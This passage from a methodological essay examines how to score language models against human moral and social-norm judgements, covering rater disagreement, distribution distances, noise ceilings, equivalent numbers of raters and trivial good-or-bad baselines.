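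*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 404 people over three to five sessions. Depending on the choice, 6 to 20 percent of answers differed from the person's usual answer, and the share was higher when some differences between the patients favoured one and some favoured the other. Some participants also relied on fewer of the patients' characteristics as the sessions went on. They could have been getting tired, or gradually working out what mattered to them. Someone fitting a model to their answers should ignore the later ones if they were tired, but prefer them if they were working out what mattered. Keswani and colleagues conclude that it's impossible to tell which explanation is right from people's choices alone. A retest can therefore separate stable judgements from unstable ones, but some of the unstable ones may come from people who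 are still working out what they think.

### Scoring a model on the whole distribution

A model can only get credit for matching people's disagreement if the score uses more than the mean. The obvious replacement is the distribution of answers, the share of raters who gave each possible answer to an item. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) contrasts this with the usual evaluation practice of keeping only the most frequent answer, which discards minority answers.

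The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions of ratings is how far, on average, the ratings in one would have to move to turn it into the other. For the scenario that splits people between −4 and +4, a model that always answers 0 has the same mean as the human ratings but a distance of 4 scale points, because every rating has to move by 4. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) prefers this measure to correlation, which ignores the shape of a distribution, and to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard alternative that is undefined when two distributions have no answers in common, as in this example. When there are only two answers, coded 0 and 1, the Wasserstein distance is the difference between the two distributions' shares of 1s.

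*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measures that difference on 1,618 real dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of the 51,776 comments (32 per dilemma) counts as one judgement, "acceptable" or "unacceptable". Because language models are trained on a great deal of Reddit text, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini retell every post in neutral terms and kept only the 7.2 percent that it never identified as coming from the forum. They asked each model for as many judgements of a dilemma as people had given. If 60 percent of people's judgements and 90 percent of the model's are "acceptable", the difference is .30.

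The best single models, all from OpenAI, had average distances of .23 to .25. A panel that combined answers from several companies' models reached .22. When at least 90 percent of people agreed, the models came close to the human shares. The distance grew as human consensus fell, reaching about .34 for the OpenAI models and .30 for the panel on the most evenly divided dilemmas. On those dilemmas, the models often gave the same verdict nearly every time, usually "acceptable".

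Some of this pattern is arithmetic. A predictor that always gives the majority's verdict has a distance of .05 where 95 percent of people agree and .45 where 55 percent agree, so its distance grows as consensus falls even though it is always right about the majority. The growing distance therefore shows that models give one-sided answers, but it doesn't necessarily mean that they understand divided cases less well.

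The averages look worse beside another simple predictor, which assigns every dilemma a 50–50 split. The dilemmas are spread almost equally over five levels of consensus, from 50–60 percent to 90–100 percent. If the dilemmas in each level average out to its midpoint, this predictor's average distance is .25 (own arithmetic), the same as GPT-4o-mini's. But the 50–50 predictor does well on divided dilemmas and badly on clear ones, while GPT-4o-mini does the opposite. A single average hides this difference, so papers need to report distances by level of consensus, as Russo and colleagues do.

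### A ceiling for distributions

Even a perfect model would not reach a distance of 0, because 32 people are only a sample. The split-half method works here too, with the distance between the halves in place of their correlation. It gives a lower limit, since smaller distances are better.

The raw distance again needs a correction for the size of the halves, but not the Spearman–Brown formula. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so dividing the distance between halves by √2 gives roughly the expected distance between two groups of the full size, and dividing it by 2 gives the expected distance between one full group and the true population share. For a dilemma with 32 judgements that divides the population evenly, the expected distance is about .14 between halves, .10 between two full groups, and .07 between one full group and the population (own arithmetic).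 A model that gives 32 separate verdicts should be compared with .10, because its answers are also a sample. A model that directly states what percentage of people would approve has no such sampling error, so it should be compared with .07.

Averaged over all five levels of consensus, a second group of 32 commenters would differ from the first by about .08 (own arithmetic). The panel's gap of .22 is nearly three times that, so sampling error can't account for most of it. But commenters can read earlier replies before they write their own, and if those replies sway them, a second thread about the same dilemma might differ by more than .08.

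Russo and colleagues also tried to close the gap. Before each judgement, they told the model which moral values to weigh, drawn at random in proportion to how often commenters on similar topics had mentioned them. The average distance fell from .22 to .08, about as close as a second group of people would come. On the most divided dilemmas, they report a fall from .31 to .05. This is surprisingly low, because thirty-two independent answers would be off by about .07 even if the model had exactly the right probability of approving each time (own arithmetic). Some of the improvement therefore probably doesn't come from representing people's views more accurately. The values also came from comments in the same data set, so a test on new dilemmas would be more convincing.

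### Deciding where people are divided

The kidney choices provide a second test, with human answers from controlled experiments. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, 14 choices between patients, 60 times each, in *Who Gets the Kidney?* The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People chose the less popular patient in 17 percent of their answers. For the models with a reported figure, the share ranged from 0.24 percent (Llama-3.3-70B) to 6.19 percent (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

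Dickerson and colleagues also used the repeated choices from Boerstler and colleagues' study. The models chose as people did in the easy cases, but in several of the contested ones most models consistently favoured the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, while people gave more to time on the waiting list. This is a stronger finding than a lack of spread in the models' answers, because a model that always sided with the majority would also lack spread but would never favour the patient most people rejected.

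Individual people can also be undecided. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across nearly all the choices, but the models rarely did. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney", or as a request for more information, changed little. Four smaller models trained on 30 decisions from each of 132 people learned to flip coins roughly as often as people did, but mostly not in the same cases. Over 60 percent of their coin flips fell on cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had not.

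### One model against many people

All these comparisons set many answers from one model against single answers from many people. One could object that this is unfair, because a model asked 60 times resembles one person asked 60 times, and we wouldn't expect one person to reproduce the disagreements of a population. The study by Boerstler and colleagues suggests how much one person's answers would vary. Across its six repeated choices, about 7 percent of answers went against the person's own usual choice. The models' figures of 0.24 to 6.19 percent come from different choices, but they look like those of one rather decided person.

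Dickerson and colleagues reply that they don't treat the model as a population. They want to know whether a deployed system's answers match those of the people it serves, and in practice many users consult the same system. This is a good reply, though a limited one. If thousands of hospitals consulted one model about a choice between two patients that divides the public 53 to 47, and it chose the same patient every time, the minority's view would disappear from the outcomes, whether or not we call the model a population.

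The reply doesn't establish that an adviser's verdicts should match the public's distribution. A system that named the second patient at random in 47 percent of cases would match it perfectly, but the patients might reasonably object to being chosen at random. Russo and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that a user who asks once sees only one verdict, however varied the others would have been. They suggest that models could set out several moral views in a single answer, but measuring the distance between verdicts would not detect that improvement.

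The spread of a model's answers may also not represent opinions at all. It depends on the *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word. Raising it from 0 to 1 reduced GPT-4o-mini's average distance in the Reddit study from .34 to .25, although the change gave the model no new information about people's views. The spread also doesn't reliably appear where people disagree. For ratings of text quality, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) finds that it correlates weakly with the spread of human ratings on some measures and not at all on others.

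The objection of unfairness fails for simulated participants, because anyone who uses a model's answers in place of people's has already treated those answers as coming from a population. Researchers can avoid the problem by simulating particular people from what they have said about themselves, so that differences between the simulations reflect differences between the people. But these simulations still don't reproduce how often people change their own answers. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports a test on 200 participants that compared two runs of interview-based simulations with the participants' own answers two weeks apart. In economic games, the simulations made the same choice both times in 89 percent of cases, while the people did so in 53 percent.

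### When the mean is a fair target

Some research questions are about averages. A psychologist who needs 20 acts that Americans, on average, condemn to different degrees can use mean ratings, or a model that predicts them, whether or not the disagreement among raters is stable. For other purposes, the mean is fair only if most people's ratings are near it. If a model is supposed to advise people or stand in for them, the mean is a poor target on contested items, especially when a retest shows that the disagreement is stable or when the disagreement is between groups or countries.

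A mean close to the end of the scale leaves little room for such disagreement. If people can choose only whole numbers from −4 to +4, a mean of −3.5 implies that at most 10 percent rated the act as even slightly ethical. A mean of −2.49, which the execution of surrendering troops received among the 30 scenarios, allows up to 30 percent, and a mean of 0 allows up to 80 percent (own arithmetic). None of the 30 scenarios has a mean near 0, so none splits people evenly, and a correlation of .99 on this set doesn't show how a model would handle one that does.

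## Comparing a model with individual people

Because people disagree, nobody's own ratings match the average perfectly, and a model may match it better than any individual does. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) reported such a result in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They used 555 scenarios, which combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing, reading and kissing, with 15 situations, such as a job interview, a church and a bus. In an earlier survey, 555 Americans (coincidentally the same number) had rated how appropriate the behaviours were from 0 to 9. Each person was given 50 scenarios to rate. The paper gives about 40 ratings per scenario, although there would be 50 if everyone had finished.

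Strimling and colleagues gave the models a different task. They prompted each model to imagine that people from the United States had rated a scenario, and to estimate the average rating to two decimal places. They collected five estimates per scenario from each model and averaged them.

The estimates of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 explained 89 percent of the variance in the human means, which corresponds to a correlation of .943. To compare the models with individuals, Strimling and colleagues used the *mean absolute error*, the average distance between someone's ratings and the group's mean ratings, regardless of direction. People could answer only in whole numbers, so the comparison was repeated with the models' estimates rounded:

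| Model | Mean error | Mean error, rounded | People it beat | People it beat, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.85 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5 had a smaller error than every participant, and after rounding it still beat all but two. Some participants might have had harder scenarios, but comparing each person with the models on that person's scenarios gave much the same result.

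### Why a prediction of the average beats an opinion

Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, calls this game "rigged in favor of humans" because the right answers are whatever humans typically say. That is true for humans as a group, but the game is rigged against any individual person.

The median standard error of the human means was 0.32, so ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2.0. If those ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a typical person is about 1.6 points away from the mean (own arithmetic). Some of that distance comes from opinion, since a person who likes kissing at the movies will rate it above average. Some comes from how people use the scale, since one person gives a 9 to anything unobjectionable and another never goes above 7. Someone could know the average rating of every scenario and still be 1.6 points off, because people were asked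 for their own ratings. GPT-4.5 was estimating the mean, so its error of 0.68 reflects only how well it predicted the mean.

The same thing happens with correlations. Calculating the leave-one-out score of every rater gives a distribution in which researchers can place the model. Spearman's rule for noisy measures predicts the typical score for k raters:

r(one person, mean of the others) = √(R₁ · Rₖ₋₁)

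Suppose the single-rater reliability R₁ is .40 and each item has 40 raters. The mean of the other 39 then has a reliability of .963, so one person's ratings correlate about .62 with it. A person who knows the population's average exactly would still score about .62 when giving their own opinion, but would reach the noise ceiling of about .98 when predicting the average. A model's score of .943 is far above .62 and a little below .98, so how impressive it looks depends on whether people gave their own opinions or predicted the average.

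### How many people a model is worth

A more informative comparison is with the average of several people. Averages become more reliable as people are added, so for most models there is a number of people, m, whose average would do equally well. If ρ is the model's correlation after correction for noise in the human means (r divided by the ceiling), then

m = ρ²(1 − R₁) / [(1 − ρ²) · R₁]

In the example, ρ² is .923, and .923 × .6 divided by .077 × .4 is about 18. The model at .943 matches the average of about 18 people. This number depends heavily on the assumed reliability (all figures are own arithmetic, with 40 raters per item):

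| Single-rater reliability | One person against the mean of the other 39 | Noise ceiling | People whose average matches a model at .943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .53 | .97 | 38 |
| .40 | .62 | .98 | 18 |
| .50 | .70 | .99 | 10 |
| .60 | .77 | .99 | 6 |

Strimling and colleagues don't report how reliable their raters are, but one can estimate m, the number of people whose average is as accurate as the model, from the mean errors. If the standard deviation among raters is 2.0, the average of about seven people would have an error of 0.68, the same as GPT-4.5. The later models each match the average of four or five people (own calculation, again assuming normally distributed errors). So a model can be more accurate than each of the 555 participants and still be no more accurate than the average of seven of them.

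Trott (2024), in *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds*, measured this number directly for ratings of words and called it the "number needed to beat". He recruited new raters for four published data sets, about ten for each list of words. He then drew groups of every size from them, averaged each group's ratings and checked how large a group had to be to match GPT-4's correlation with the published means. The number was above 1 for all four data sets and in some cases only 2. To keep careless raters from making GPT-4 look better by comparison, Trott had excluded people who failed an attention check or whose ratings hardly correlated with the published ones. The number depends on the kind of rater, and these exclusions will have lowered it, since fewer good raters than bad ones are needed to match a model.

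Converting correlations to an equivalent number of people also separates models whose correlations look alike. For the 30 scenarios of Schröder and colleagues, where a single rater's reliability is about .76, one person should correlate about .87 with the mean of the others. GPT-3.5's correlation of .97 is equivalent to that of the average of about 5 people, and GPT-4o-mini's .991 to that of about 19 (own arithmetic). Near the top of the scale, small differences in r correspond to many people, so rounding matters. A published ".97" could be equivalent to anything from four people to six.

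A model can agree with the consensus better than most individuals do and still be only as accurate as the average of a few of them. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, Uehara (2026) used ratings of English learners' fluency from about 80 trained raters. An automatic scorer correlated .818 with the consensus, better than 81 percent of the raters. Given a single-rater reliability of .371, this is about as accurate as the average of four raters (own arithmetic). Uehara concludes only that the scorer is at least as trustworthy as one trained human, and says that it doesn't match the panel. The same data show why a single "human score" can mislead. The raters' mean correlation with the consensus was .62, but the median was .73, because some raters agreed with it poorly and lowered the mean. A model that correlated .70 would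 therefore score above the mean but below more than half of the raters.

### From beating everyone to understanding norms

GPT-4.5's ranking above all 555 participants can't alone establish that it understands norms better than they do, because people and models were doing different things. A spreadsheet listing the average answers of seven strangers would have done about as well as GPT-4.5, and nobody would say that the spreadsheet understands norms better than the participants. GPT-4.5 did have to get its estimates from what it had learned in training, which is a real achievement.

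Strimling and colleagues accept that the tasks differ but defend the comparison. They argue that people rating social appropriateness are reporting a shared norm more than a personal preference, so each participant was in effect estimating what society thinks. They cite psychological research on how people infer one another's attitudes.

This defence is fairly plausible for whistling in an elevator, where what is appropriate depends largely on what other people will put up with, but it doesn't explain away the personal use of the scale. Some of the research they cite also counts against it. That research concerns *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people privately hold one view and wrongly believe that most others hold another. In such cases, a person's own answer and their estimate of everyone else's differ, and if a study asks for only one of them, its data can't show which one people gave.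 The defence is weaker still for moral ratings, because the few people who rated the execution of surrendering troops as ethical were probably not trying to report the opinion of the average American.

Strimling and colleagues recommend giving people the same task as the models, which would settle much of this. *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* did so with the same 555 scenarios, asking 320 people to estimate the American averages and comparing their estimates with those of six language models. The models still clearly beat the average person, so the difference in instructions can't be the whole explanation. The original claim holds in a weaker form, with "the average person" in place of "everyone".

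People's estimates were often extreme, as if they were still judging the act right or wrong. This suggests that part of what they lacked was a sense of how ratings average out. For example, the mean rating for kissing at the movies is 4.57. Somebody may know that some people don't mind it and others hate it, without realising that their ratings average to a number near the middle. This is debatable, but I would not count that as a poorer understanding of the norm, because it makes no difference to how they behave at the movies.

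The result can be quite different when people and models both answer yes or no. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) gave 2,046 people and 35 models statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and asked each respondent whether they agreed and whether most other people would. A respondent's score combines how often their own view matches the majority's with how often they correctly predict the majority's view. More than two thirds of the models scored below the median person, and the best model did as well as 64.5 percent of people.

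Many of those models were small or old, but that doesn't fully explain the result, because some small ones matched or beat GPT-4. The contrast with Strimling and colleagues could also come from the material, since the statements were about common sense in general. Still, a yes-or-no format removes the advantage of a precise numerical estimate, and half of the score depends on the respondent's own view. Anyone who claims that models know norms better than people therefore needs to specify the question each side answered.

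Even with identical questions, these tests would measure only knowledge. Haggstrom likes the study but objects to a blog post in which three of the study's authors move from claims about a model's knowledge of social norms to claims about its inclination to follow them. People break norms they know well, and a model can too.

### Errors that models share

GPT-4.5's largest errors were very large for a model that outperformed every person. The table shows some of them, with the other models' errors on the same scenarios. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour less appropriate than people did.

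| Scenario | Human mean | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Read in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | 1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Run at a football game | 4.55 | 3.22 | 1.14 | 3.30 | 1.97 |
| Read on a downtown sidewalk | 4.45 | 3.19 | 2.22 | −1.20 | 3.07 |
| Kiss at the movies | 4.57 | 2.84 | 2.96 | 2.18 | 1.54 |
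| Mumble at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Read in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |

Claude Sonnet 4 rated reading in class at about 2 on a scale from 0 to 9. Strimling and colleagues attribute the error on reading in church to ambiguous wording, suggesting that participants took "read in church" to mean reading hymns and prayers, while the models treated it as being absorbed in a book. For kissing at the movies, they suspect that the training data contain many romantic scenes in cinemas and too little about the annoyance to people nearby. For mumbling at the movies, they think the models' ratings reflected the word's usual negative associations and not the fact that mumbling is the least disturbing way to talk there. They call such explanations speculative. GPT-5 erred in the opposite direction on reading in church, so that error is hard to attribute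 to a fixed limit of learning from text. The two errors at the movies are better candidates for such a limit, because all four models made them.

Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated between .29 and .60, with an average of .49. Roughly .1 of this correlation is an artefact (own arithmetic). Every model's error is its distance from the same human mean, so chance error in that mean affects all the models alike. The rest is a real tendency for models to err on the same scenarios.

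Models share errors, which limits what a second model can add. Averaging four people with independent errors halves the typical error. With errors correlated at .49, averaging four equally accurate models would reduce it by only about a fifth (own arithmetic). *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* found that combining models, or repeated runs of one model, helped little, while combining people's estimates helped a great deal and mixtures of people and models did best. Ten runs of a model equivalent to seven people are therefore not equivalent to seventy people.

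### When "human-level" means one person

Other studies call a model human-level when it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rate how strongly other models' answers express values such as security or benevolence. Three undergraduates rated 150 of the same answers. GPT-4o's ratings correlated .748 with a student's on average, and the students' ratings correlated .760 with one another's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's agreement is on a par with people's and that GPT-4o is a "reliable proxy" for human assessment.

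The two correlations are comparable because each is between two individual raters. They support the claim that GPT-4o is about as good as one student. The correlation of .760 between students is low partly because both students' ratings are noisy, and even a perfect predictor would have correlated only about .87 with a single student. By the formula above, GPT-4o is worth about 0.9 of a student. On a second rating, of how far the answers endorse each value, the correlations were .735 for GPT-4o and .763 between students, which makes GPT-4o worth about three quarters of a student (own arithmetic).

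GPT-4o's ratings are good enough wherever one student's would be. But researchers who want better data can average the ratings of several students, because their independent errors partly cancel out. The average of three students would correlate about .95 with the average of a large group of such students, compared with .86 for GPT-4o (own arithmetic). Averaging repeated ratings from GPT-4o would hardly raise its correlation if most of its errors recur each time, as they do with the social norms.

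### Ranking a model among annotators

Leave-one-out scores work well with 40 raters per item, but many moral datasets have fewer. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) studied tweets, Reddit comments and news extracts. Annotators had marked whether each text expressed each of the five moral concerns in moral foundations theory: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The tweets have about 3.8 annotations each, the Reddit comments 3.4 and the news extracts 1.3 (own arithmetic).

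Skorski and Landowska criticise an earlier comparison by Bulla and colleagues, which found language models superior to people. They object that it took the strict majority's label as the truth, which excluded subtler texts on which annotators disagreed, and that it ranked annotators by leave-one-out scores, which they consider statistically fragile. They don't explain why the scores are fragile, but the counts above suggest a likely reason. Leaving out one of four annotators leaves three, whose majority may be wrong, and most of the news extracts had only one annotator, so leaving that person out would leave nobody to compare with.

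Their alternative is a Bayesian method that estimates the true labels and the annotators' reliability together. Each annotator j has a table of probabilities θⱼ for giving answer y when the true label is k. If πₖ is how common label k is overall, then for a given text

P(k is true) ∝ πₖ · ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yⱼ)

The method therefore gives more weight to a report of fairness from an annotator who rarely reports it wrongly. It searches for the labels and reliabilities that best fit all the annotations. Skorski and Landowska then added one language model at a time as a further annotator, and ranked the human annotators and the models by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of moral texts identified as moral and the share of other texts identified as not moral.

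The models typically ranked in the top quarter. They missed 19.4 percent of the moral content on average, against 52.7 percent for people, but raised more false alarms (16.1 against 10.1 percent). Their ranks also varied a lot. On the Reddit comments, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick were at the 43rd percentile for fairness and the 14th for whether a comment had any moral content. That collection had only six annotators, so the 14th percentile means last of seven, counting the model (own arithmetic).

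The method also lets a model influence the standard it is judged by. In the news collection, a text has 1.3 human annotations on average, so the model that labels every text supplies more than 40 percent of the labels used to estimate the true ones (own arithmetic). If it labels consistently, the estimate may shift towards its answers, and people who disagree with it will look unreliable. However, an outside expert agreed with the models in most of a selection of cases where they had found much more moral content than people had. Estimating the true labels from the human annotations alone and then scoring the model against them would be a cleaner test, though 1.3 annotations per text may be too few.

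## How well a simple good-or-bad rule predicts moral ratings

A model can agree with average moral ratings better than most people do and still do no better than a very crude rule. A rule that scores every good act +1 and every bad act −1 correlates .992 with the human means on the 30 scenarios of Schröder and colleagues, while GPT-4o-mini's ratings correlate .991 (own arithmetic, as are all figures for the 30 scenarios in this section). Yet the rule gives the same score to shaking a baby until it suffers brain damage and closing an elevator door on an elderly neighbour.

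This rule is called the *one-bit baseline* because it uses only one bit of information about each act, whether the act is good or bad. Other trivial baselines use even less information.

### Baselines that know less than good from bad

The least informed predictor gives every scenario the same rating. Its Pearson correlation with human ratings is undefined, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of the predictions, which is zero.

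Writers may need different numbers of words to set up good and bad acts, so text length alone could predict moral ratings. On the 30 scenarios, however, the number of words correlates only .03 with the human means.

Counting pleasant and unpleasant words uses some of the content, but the 30 scenarios show how easily it could go wrong. In one, someone shaves their head because their partner has cancer, which is a kind act even though the sentence describing it uses unpleasant words. Another describes someone cheating by taking a shortcut to win a marathon, with hardly any unpleasant words.

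Xie, Hirst and Xu (2020), in *Contextualized moral inference*, compared this kind of baseline with several based on *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent words or sentences so that those with similar uses get similar numbers. They used three collections of short moral scenarios and trained standard classifiers to sort each scenario into a category such as loyal, disloyal or unfair. The table gives the average accuracy of four classifiers:

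| What the classifier knew | 500 good and bad acts, 10 categories | 132 bad acts, 5 categories | 69 bad acts, 5 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average emotional ratings of the words | 10% | 21% | 36% |
| Average of all the word embeddings | 13% | 29% | 35% |
| Embedding of the main verb only | 30% | 46% | 42% |
| Embedding of the whole sentence | 48% | 58% | 45% |

Xie and colleagues put chance at 10 percent for all three collections, which is too low for the two with five categories. On the smallest collection, several of the weaker classifiers have the same accuracy, 37.95 percent, so they probably chose the largest category every time. On the other two collections, using the main verb worked much better than using the average of all the words, perhaps because averaging dilutes the verb's contribution.

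These figures are accuracies, so they can't be compared with correlations, and the task was to name the kind of virtue or vice, which is harder than telling good from bad. For the easier task, *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) found that word embeddings could separate positive from negative moral words substantially better than chance. Xie and colleagues also saw acceptable and unacceptable acts separate cleanly when they plotted the sentence embeddings of their largest collection.

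A verb alone doesn't always tell you whether an action is good or bad, as "kill time" shows. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) asked 29 students yes-or-no questions about bare verbs and about the same verbs in context, and context changed the answers significantly. They then used BERT, an early language model, to embed questions such as "Should I lie?" for a set of positive, neutral and negative verbs, and found the direction along which these embeddings differed most. A phrase's position along that direction is its moral score. The direction accounted for only about a quarter of the variance in the embeddings. The scores still correlated well with people's opinions, even though nobody had trained BERT on moral ratings.

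Published correlations for such predictors vary widely. *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021) predicted how often people saw moral content in tweets that mentioned a given person or thing. Older word embeddings reached .31 when the predictor used the topic of the tweets, and about .10 when it didn't. For ratings of how right or wrong an action is, *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) reports .82 for an embedding model from OpenAI and .53 for one from Google. None of these predictors comes near .99, so telling from text whether an action is good or bad takes more than a list of unpleasant words.

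### The one-bit baseline, step by step

The 16 good acts have an average human rating of 2.99 and the 14 bad acts one of −2.75, so the two classes are D = 5.74 scale points apart. With n(good) and n(bad) for the sizes of the classes and N for the total, the sum of squares between the classes is

n(good) · n(bad) / N · D² = 16 · 14 / 30 · 5.74² = 245.9

The squared distances of all 30 human means from their overall average add up to 250.0. The difference between good and bad therefore accounts for 98.35 percent of the variance, and the one-bit baseline's correlation is the square root of that share:

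√(245.9 / 250.0) = .992

Any two values would give the same correlation, as long as the good acts get the higher one. The rule's correlation rounds to .99, the same as for GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70b and CENTAUR, and above GPT-3.5's .97. The formula that converts a correlation into a number of people makes the rule equivalent to the average of about 21 raters. That figure reflects the items more than the rule, which is a reason to be careful with such equivalents when the items are so far apart.

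Coding a single act wrongly, for example by counting the refusal of a job at a weapons company as bad, would lower the correlation to .94. But someone who codes the sentences without seeing the ratings is unlikely to make many such mistakes, because all 30 are clear cases. Schröder and colleagues don't explain why they chose these scenarios, but clear cases suit their experiment, which tests whether a small change of wording turns a good or bad act into something else.

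### Why the order within a class hardly counts

The *within-class correlation* is the correlation computed separately among the good acts and among the bad acts. It shows whether a model knows which good acts people consider better and which bad acts they consider worse. The overall correlation contains this information, but gives it very little weight. Write B(h) for the share of the variance in the human means that lies between the two classes, B(m) for the same share in the model's ratings, and r(w) for the pooled within-class correlation, which combines both classes after subtracting each class's own average. If the model puts the good acts above the bad ones on average, then

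r = √[B(h) · B(m)] + r(w) · √[(1 − B(h)) · (1 − B(m))]

The term before the plus sign is what the model gains from separating the classes. The other term is what it gains or loses by its ordering within them. For GPT-4o-mini, B(h) is .9835 and B(m) is .9960, so

r = .990 + r(w) · .008

The model's pooled within-class correlation is .15, which adds .001 to the overall correlation and brings it to .991. With the same two shares, a perfect linear match within both classes would have raised the overall correlation only to .998. A perfectly reversed match, with every comparison between two good acts or two bad acts backwards, would have lowered it only to .982.

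### How GPT-4o-mini orders the acts

Separate calculations for the two classes give these results:

| | 16 good acts | 14 bad acts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini's correlation with the human means | −.09 | .56 |
| 95 percent confidence interval | −.56 to .42 | .05 to .84 |
| Noise ceiling | .94 | .96 |

The ceilings come from applying the variance formula to each class separately, assuming about 187 raters. The ceiling for the good acts is slightly above the rough figure of .92 given earlier, because people disagree less about good acts than about bad ones. Noise in the human ratings therefore can't explain why GPT-4o-mini does so poorly within the classes.

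Among the good acts, GPT-4o-mini's ratings show no sign of following the human order. It rates refusing the weapons job and campaigning for wrongfully convicted prisoners at 3.86, near the top of its range, while people put both among their four lowest. Disagreement among people may partly explain this. The standard deviations of their ratings range from 1.46 to 2.19 for the five good acts with the lowest means, and from 1.01 to 1.17 for the five with the highest. Some of the low means probably reflect a minority who thought little of the act, which a model can't predict just from how admirable the act seems. The apparent stray answer on the coat item makes little difference, since the correlation without it would be −.05.

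The correlation is higher among the bad acts, at .56, but much of it depends on two of them. GPT-4o-mini gives its mildest ratings to whipping the pony and closing the elevator door, which people also judged fairly mildly. Without these two, the correlation falls to .27. The model rates all the other bad acts between −3.80 and −4.00, which leaves little room to rank them. It gives −4.00 to shaking the baby, executing surrendering troops and a morgue employee eating pizza off a dead body, which people rated −3.49, −2.49 and −2.82.

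A rule that rates longer sentences as worse predicts the order of the 14 bad acts at least as well, correlating .65 with the human means. Longer sentences may contain more aggravating detail, such as the brain damage or the hot day, or the result may be luck. I found the rule by trying it on these same items, so I wouldn't expect it to hold elsewhere. Still, it shows that a correlation of .56 on 14 items establishes little.

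### How the spread of the items changes the baseline

The one-bit baseline does so well here because the items form two distant clusters. Suppose instead that the human means were spread evenly over the whole scale. A rule could divide the scale into g equal bands and give every item in a band the same value. Its correlation with the means would be

√(1 − 1/g²)

On evenly spread items, a rule that sorts conduct into two bands, good and bad (the one-bit baseline), would score .87. Three bands would score .94 and four .97 (own arithmetic). A model at .95 would therefore be clearly better than the good-or-bad rule, but only about as good as a rule with three or four bands.

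Cho and colleagues wrote 17 sentences about actions, of which seven are moral (such as donating a kidney to a stranger), three neutral (such as taking the elevator) and seven immoral (such as selling counterfeit cancer medication). They made four versions of each sentence, from flawless to full of grammatical errors, so the 68 sentences describe only 17 actions. About 41 people rated each sentence's morality, and another group rated its grammar.

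Of the 34 chat models in the full results, 33 give moral ratings that correlate between .97 and .99 with the human ratings, and the other model's ratings correlate at .91. Qwen3 235B's correlation is .99, and the division into moral, neutral and immoral accounts for about 98.6 percent of the variance in its moral ratings. Because both relationships are so strong, a rule that gives one value to each of those three grades must correlate at least .95 with the human ratings (own arithmetic).

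Because the items are so far apart, the score barely distinguishes the models. GPT-3.5 gets .97, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B and Claude Opus 4.6, released years after GPT-3.5, both get .98. It would be surprising if these models were equally good at moral judgement. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes another test with a high correlation, which also used a mixture of moral, neutral and immoral situations, 60 in total.

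### When moral goodness leaks into other ratings

Cho and colleagues varied the grammar to find out whether models keep different kinds of goodness apart. People do. Their ratings of the sentences' morality and grammar correlate only .05. Several models do not, although the confusion runs in one direction. Grammatical errors had no detectable effect on the moral ratings of any model in the paper's item-by-item analyses, but moral content affected many models' ratings of grammar. (One sentence in the paper reads as if errors lowered the moral ratings, but the analyses show otherwise.)

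GPT-3.5's grammar ratings correlate .70 with people's grammar ratings and .56 with people's moral ratings. On a scale from −10 to +10, Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. It gave 9.29 to a sentence about spending one's retirement money on clean water, although that sentence contains an error as quoted in the paper. The large commercial models' grammar ratings mostly did not track moral ratings in this way. Claude Opus 4.6's grammar ratings correlate .98 with people's grammar ratings and .06 with their moral ratings.

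One possible explanation is that both immoral acts and bad grammar are rare in text, so a model might react to anything unusual. Cho and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 7B with sentences to which the model assigned about the same probability at every level of error, and its ratings of morality and grammar still correlated .40. They found further evidence by reversing the direction in the model's internal activations that separates very good acts from very bad ones. This improved the model's judgements of grammar and its estimates of what objects cost, whose correlation with real prices rose from .20 to .55 at best.

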